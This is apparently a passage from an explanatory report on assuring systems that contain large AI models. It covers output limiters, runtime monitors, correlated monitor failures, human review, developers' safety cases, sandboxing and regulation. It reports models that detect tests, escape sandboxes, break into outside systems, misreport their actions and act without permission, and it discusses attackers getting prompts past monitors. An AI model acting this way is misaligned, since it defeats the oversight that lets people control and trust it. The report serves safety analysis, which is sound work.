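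| Medical devices, US | FDA draft guidance | Non-binding | Performance on independent patient data, risk assessment and monitoring | AI in medical devices |
| Security | Common Criteria | Voluntary unless a buyer or law requires it | No substitute for weights | No special provision for AI |
| Security, US | NIST SP 800-53 | Mandatory for federal systems | Restricted functions around the model; no substitute for a trace | No special provision for weights |
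| Security, US | NIST's AI overlays | Proposed in August 2025 | Controls that protect AI systems and their components | Generative and predictive AI, and agents |
| Security, UK | Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Voluntary | Management of risks from superfluous functions | AI in general, including generative models |

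## How is a case made for a system that contains a very large model?

If nobody can trace a model's weights or prove what it will do, developers can still design the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do no serious harm. They then have to justify the parts around the model, most of which can be ordinary software. This works when a simple program can recognise an unsafe output, but much less well when the output is free text or a long series of actions, as it often is with the largest models.

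Adelard describes three claims that an operator can make about an AI component:

- The system stays safe whatever the component does.
- The component could cause harm, but something else prevents it.
- The component could cause harm, but using it removes a larger risk.

An operator can make different claims for different hazards. The claim for the robot that keeps workers away from radiation depends on the robot removing a larger risk. The other two claims depend on how the system handles the model's outputs.

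### Limiting the outputs

Suppose a power station uses a large model to read weather forecasts, maintenance notes and sensor logs and recommend a flow for a cooling pump. Engineers have shown that any flow between 40% and 60% of the maximum is safe. A short program sits between the model and the pump.

```c
double limit_flow(double requested)
{
    if (requested >= 40.0 && requested <= 60.0) {   /* MON-1 */
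        return requested;
    }
    return 50.0;                                    /* MON-2 */
}
```

MON-1 requires the program to pass on a flow within the range, and MON-2 requires it to use 50% otherwise. Three tests, with requests of 55, 39 and 61, give full MC/DC. The program contains no extraneous code. If the model's output isn't a valid number, both comparisons are false and the pump runs at 50%. This evidence doesn't depend on how many weights the model has.

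Adelard cautions that such an argument has to cover every possible output, including every combination of outputs if there are several, so it suits only simple output spaces or systems with physical constraints. A sequence of outputs can also be unsafe even if each output is safe. A model that is sensitive to noise might switch its output between 40% and 60% every few seconds and wear out the pump, so the engineers would probably need another requirement to limit how fast the flow can change.

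The limit also doesn't show whether the model is useful. As Adelard points out, a random number generator would be just as safe. The operator still has to show that the model does better than conventional control, but ordinary performance tests can do that, and a mistake in them would cost money without making the system less safe.

All of this assumes the model cannot bypass the limit. Engineers could run `limit_flow` on its own computer, accept only a number from the model, and give the model no other route to the pump. If an attacker then took over the model's server, the pump would still receive a flow setting between 40% and 60%. CNSC, ONR and NRC likewise suggest combining AI with the simplest technology that can stop unknown failures from causing harm, and they expect separation and diversity to remain useful.

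### Adelard's monitor architecture

Fixed limits aren't enough when the safe range depends on conditions. The system then needs a runtime monitor, which checks the model in operation and starts a recovery when it detects a problem. Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example for the pump | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Inputs and operating conditions | River temperature is within the range covered by tests | Hard to define for images or text |
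| Health | The model's internal state | The model reports high confidence | Depends on the model it is checking |
| Behaviour | The model's outputs | Flow is safe at the current temperature | Tight limits remove much of the benefit of using AI |

An environment monitor for text or images may have to learn from the training data what a normal input looks like, in which case it has many of the same assurance problems as the model. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such monitors. Changing the environment may be easier, for example by installing lights so that a camera never has to work in the dark.

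Adelard's architecture combines the checks by dividing operating conditions into regions. The system poses no danger in the safe region, and tests have shown that the model performs well in the effective region. Normal operation should stay within the operational envelope, a smaller area inside both.

| Conditions at the pump | Safe? | Effective? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal river temperature | Yes | Yes | Continue |
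| Slightly unusual temperature, still covered by tests | Yes | Yes | Continue and let the system recover |
| Warmer than in any test, but the plant can still cool itself | Yes | No | Hand over before there is any danger |
| Cooling close to its limit | No | Yes or no | Move the plant to a safe state |

A safety argument should rest on the safe region rather than the effective region. The safe region's boundary comes from an analysis of the plant, so engineers can defend it without understanding the model. Tests of the model set the boundary of the effective region, and Adelard warns that isolated failures may remain inside that region.

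Recovery also needs a safe fallback. The pump can fall back to 50%, which is always safe. Adelard expects few AI systems to have a conventional backup that can do the same job, so the system will usually hand over to a person. Simply withholding the output isn't always safe, as with the runway-sign system.

### How much does a monitor help?

Suppose a model gives an unsafe output once in 1,000 demands and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those. If the misses are independent of what made the output unsafe, the system fails with probability

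1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5% of the unsafe outputs also defeat the monitor, perhaps because the same unusual input confuses both. The monitor still misses one in 1,000 of the rest. The probability becomes

1/1,000 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/19,600,

or about one failure in 20,000 demands. The system is about 50 times worse than the independent calculation suggests. Making the monitor perfect on the other 95% would barely change the result.

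The 5% is only an illustration, but the problem occurs even in ordinary software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. CNSC, ONR and NRC raise the related concern that if several reactors use the same AI system, a single flaw could affect all of them.

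Testing for independence takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 unsafe outputs, developers must test it on about 3,000 unsafe outputs without a miss. If the model produces one unsafe output per 1,000 demands, collecting them takes about 3 million demands. By the 3/*p* rule, testing the whole system directly for a failure rate below one in a million takes the same number, so multiplying the two rates does not reduce the testing needed.

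The multiplication is worthwhile when developers have other evidence about the monitor. They can read the code of `limit_flow` and test it on any number without waiting for the model to produce that number. Whatever makes the model produce a wrong number does not stop `limit_flow` from comparing that number correctly with 60.0.

### When can a monitor be specified?

A monitor's task has to be easier than the model's. Adelard notes that if a conventional program could compute the correct output for every input, the operator would use that program instead of the model. `limit_flow` is possible because it only has to distinguish safe flows from unsafe ones, while the model chooses among the safe ones.

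The same approach works for some much harder tasks. A model could propose a railway timetable, and a conventional program could reject any timetable that puts two trains on the same section of track at once. The program doesn't need to be able to write a good timetable itself. Adelard's examples are simulating a design and trying a plan on a digital twin, a computer model of the real plant. The AI can be worth using in such applications even if it fails most of the time, as long as the check is reliable.

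Open-ended text is the hard case because nobody can write down the set of safe answers. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be good advice for one medicine and dangerous for another, and its safety also depends on who is reading. A program that looks for forbidden words would miss the danger because each word is harmless on its own.

Developers can narrow the task by letting the model choose only from, say, 200 answers that doctors have approved. Each answer is then easy to review, but the model can still choose one that is wrong for the patient. Developers could argue that every output is safe only if all 200 answers were harmless for anyone who might ask.

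Actions are difficult for a similar reason. Reading a customer file and sending an email may both be permitted, but together they can leak the file. Adelard doubts that anyone could list every sequence of actions a fully autonomous system could take. Without such a list, a monitor can often react only after the system has entered an unsafe state.

The usual answer is to use another model as the monitor. Adelard accepts that some AI behaviour may be too complex for a conventional monitor, and suggests that the monitoring model could be simpler or easier to explain. But if both models learned from similar text, they may fail on the same inputs, and an attacker can search for prompts that get past both. Measuring each model separately is therefore not enough to justify the one-in-a-million figure for the pair, which assumes that their failures are independent.

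### People as the last check

Adelard describes three ways of involving people: the AI acts only on request, a person approves its important decisions, or a person supervises and can step in. It considers the second the most realistic for nuclear plants. Human approval doesn't suit decisions that are fast or numerous. If a reviewer takes two minutes to check each output and the model produces one every ten seconds, the operator needs 12 reviewers working without a break.

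False alarms make this worse. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs. In a million demands, it would raise 9,990 false alarms and about 1,000 real ones, so about ten out of every eleven alerts would be false. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing alerts too quickly.

A person may also miss a wrong answer because it looks plausible. An explanation from the model helps only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and Adelard judges that current explanation methods don't meet that standard. An operator can check the cooling pump by comparing the flow with the temperature, but someone checking a long legal summary may have to redo all the work.

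### What developers of the largest models offer

An operator who buys access to a large model usually gets neither a trace nor the weights. The developer offers other evidence, starting with a system card, which reports the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Capability evaluations test whether the model can do something dangerous, and alignment evaluations test whether it tends to act against its instructions or its developer's intentions. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, leading developers' policies call for evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities, and they set conditions for halting development if safeguards aren't sufficient.

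Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, shows the value and limits of this evidence. It reports tests for dangerous knowledge, deception and resistance to malicious instructions, as well as outside testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research. It also reports that the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, misbehaviour increased in some tests.

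A program that behaves differently under test is a familiar problem. In the landing-gear example, an engineer could find the `test_mode` branch by reading the code. Anthropic's researchers had to look for internal signals that seemed related and observe how the model behaved without them. That is better than relying on test scores alone, but they can't show that they found every such signal.

The tests may be too simple. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic warns that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. The article also reports that most testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

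### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Developers can combine this evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal does not cover companies that build products on someone else's model, so the operator of the cooling pump would still have to make a separate case for the plant.

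OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for such arguments. OpenAI believes developers should be required to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

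The technical part covers three areas. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives examples of each:

- **Alignment training:** people and AI agents check the training tasks so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating. Developers also track whether it recognises tests.
- **Containment:** the model runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Developers repeatedly use versions of the model to attack the sandbox and fix the gaps.
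- **Monitoring:** a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person and can pause the run.

OpenAI says that automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because the model could learn from the grading to make its reasoning look innocent. If it did, a monitor that reads the reasoning would lose much of its value, and a larger fraction of failures would be common to both the model and the monitor.

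卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training, describes how a safety case is reviewed. Someone outside the group that wrote the case looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case's claims.

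The table compares this evidence with its closest counterpart in DO-178C.

| OpenAI's evidence | What it can show | DO-178C counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of training tasks and graders | The team removed known rewards for cheating | Review of requirements | A link from the tasks to the trained weights |
| Tests of the model's behaviour | How the model behaved on those tests | Tests based on requirements | Complete requirements, and a measure of what the tests missed |
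| Attacks on the sandbox | Which escape routes the attackers found and closed | Proof that separated software parts can't interfere | Evidence that no other route exists |
| Live monitoring | Known kinds of misbehaviour trigger an alert | No direct counterpart | A reliable rate of missed events |
| Dissent report and vetoes | Somebody challenged the argument | Independent verification at the stricter levels | Agreed criteria for passing |
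| Records that nobody can alter | What the agents did | Configuration records | Why the weights produced that behaviour |

The sandbox and the alert system consist mostly or entirely of ordinary code. Developers could trace that code to requirements and measure its structural coverage, which they can't do for the model. This would be a practical use of code-level assurance at a company that trains very large models, because a mistake in those programs can let a model out of the sandbox.

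The guidelines also don't cover deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An argument that a training run is safe for OpenAI to continue doesn't establish that the finished model is safe to deploy in a hospital.

In November, OpenAI set out its approach to later stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and runs training without live internet access. This is Adelard's second claim, that the component could cause harm but something else prevents it.

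### How well does the monitoring work?

BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring, including probes that read the model's internal activity, reviewer models that examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents that go through the full record. In Adelard's terms, the probes are health monitors and the reviewer models are behaviour monitors. All of these monitors either depend on the model's internals or are models themselves, so they may well fail in some of the same cases as the model.

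According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers.

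An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how well monitoring works. Agents under test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later expanded its monitoring in response and replayed the record of the incident through it. The expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, which would have left plenty of time to act. But because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring in response to this same incident, the replay may overstate how well it would detect a new one.

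The September incident is better evidence because it was new. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. Still, one detection in one known escape supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the monitor catches at least 5% of such escapes. Any others it missed might not have been discovered.

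OpenAI has also tested its monitoring against simulated attempts to evade or disable it, according to Business Standard. Simulations can supply far more cases than real incidents do, but developers must first think of each kind of attempt.

### Outside assessors

Outside assessors could test these claims without having written them. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

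1. Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are more specific than "the model is safe", and evidence could count against each of them. The only support available for the second and third is that nobody has seen subversion so far. The fourth is close to the question of whether the model and the monitor fail together.

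OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. An aviation authority can withhold approval if it doesn't get the evidence it asks for, whereas these assessors can only report that something was missing.

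### What the law asks for

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents. These must cover the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model was designed to optimise, and where the data came from. The documents resemble the record that Aravantinos and Diehl proposed for a trained network, and have the same limits.

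The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model with recognised methods, including adversarial tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Under it, developers write a report explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. This report is close to a safety case.

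None of this requires traceability or structural coverage. The European Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, to conduct its own evaluation. An evaluator could use that access to inspect the inference software, but not to explain the model's behaviour.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act relies even more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a model, summarise their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require code-level evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both this law and the EU's.

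### Should anyone call this assurance?

The best argument for the word is that the evidence has changed decisions. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking for permission. OpenAI also paused training after the escapes in July and September.

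DO-178C also relies heavily on process, without explaining why that is enough. Nuclear operators, too, build layers of protection around parts they can't fully trust. Developers of large models could reasonably say they are doing the same with a newer technology.

But nuclear engineers can usually state what each layer has to stop, and the 2026 incidents suggest that AI developers often can't. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. This was a sensible response, but the failures meant that passing the earlier tests had not shown the model was ready for that use.

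The incidents also undermine an assumption behind most safety cases, that engineers can draw a boundary around the system and describe the conditions outside it. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin with this step, and argues that it isn't clear how to apply these methods to advanced AI because doing so immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. In the July incident, the agents reached Hugging Face, which was outside any boundary the developers had in mind. A model that looks for ways around its restrictions also doesn't fail at random, as hardware can, so a low failure rate in ordinary use may not predict what it will do.

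AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a government paper, similarly says that recent progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and that new risks are appearing during development itself. AISI plans to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but isn't trying to impose requirements.

"Assurance" therefore seems a fair name for the general effort to build confidence, but a misleading one if it suggests evidence comparable to DO-178C's. Whether such evidence is available depends on how the model is used as much as on the model itself. The power station could put GPT-6.1 Astra behind `limit_flow` and still show that the pump never receives an unsafe flow, provided that the model has no other way to reach the pump. A company that gives the same model access to its email, files and servers has no equivalent of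 the 40% to 60% range.
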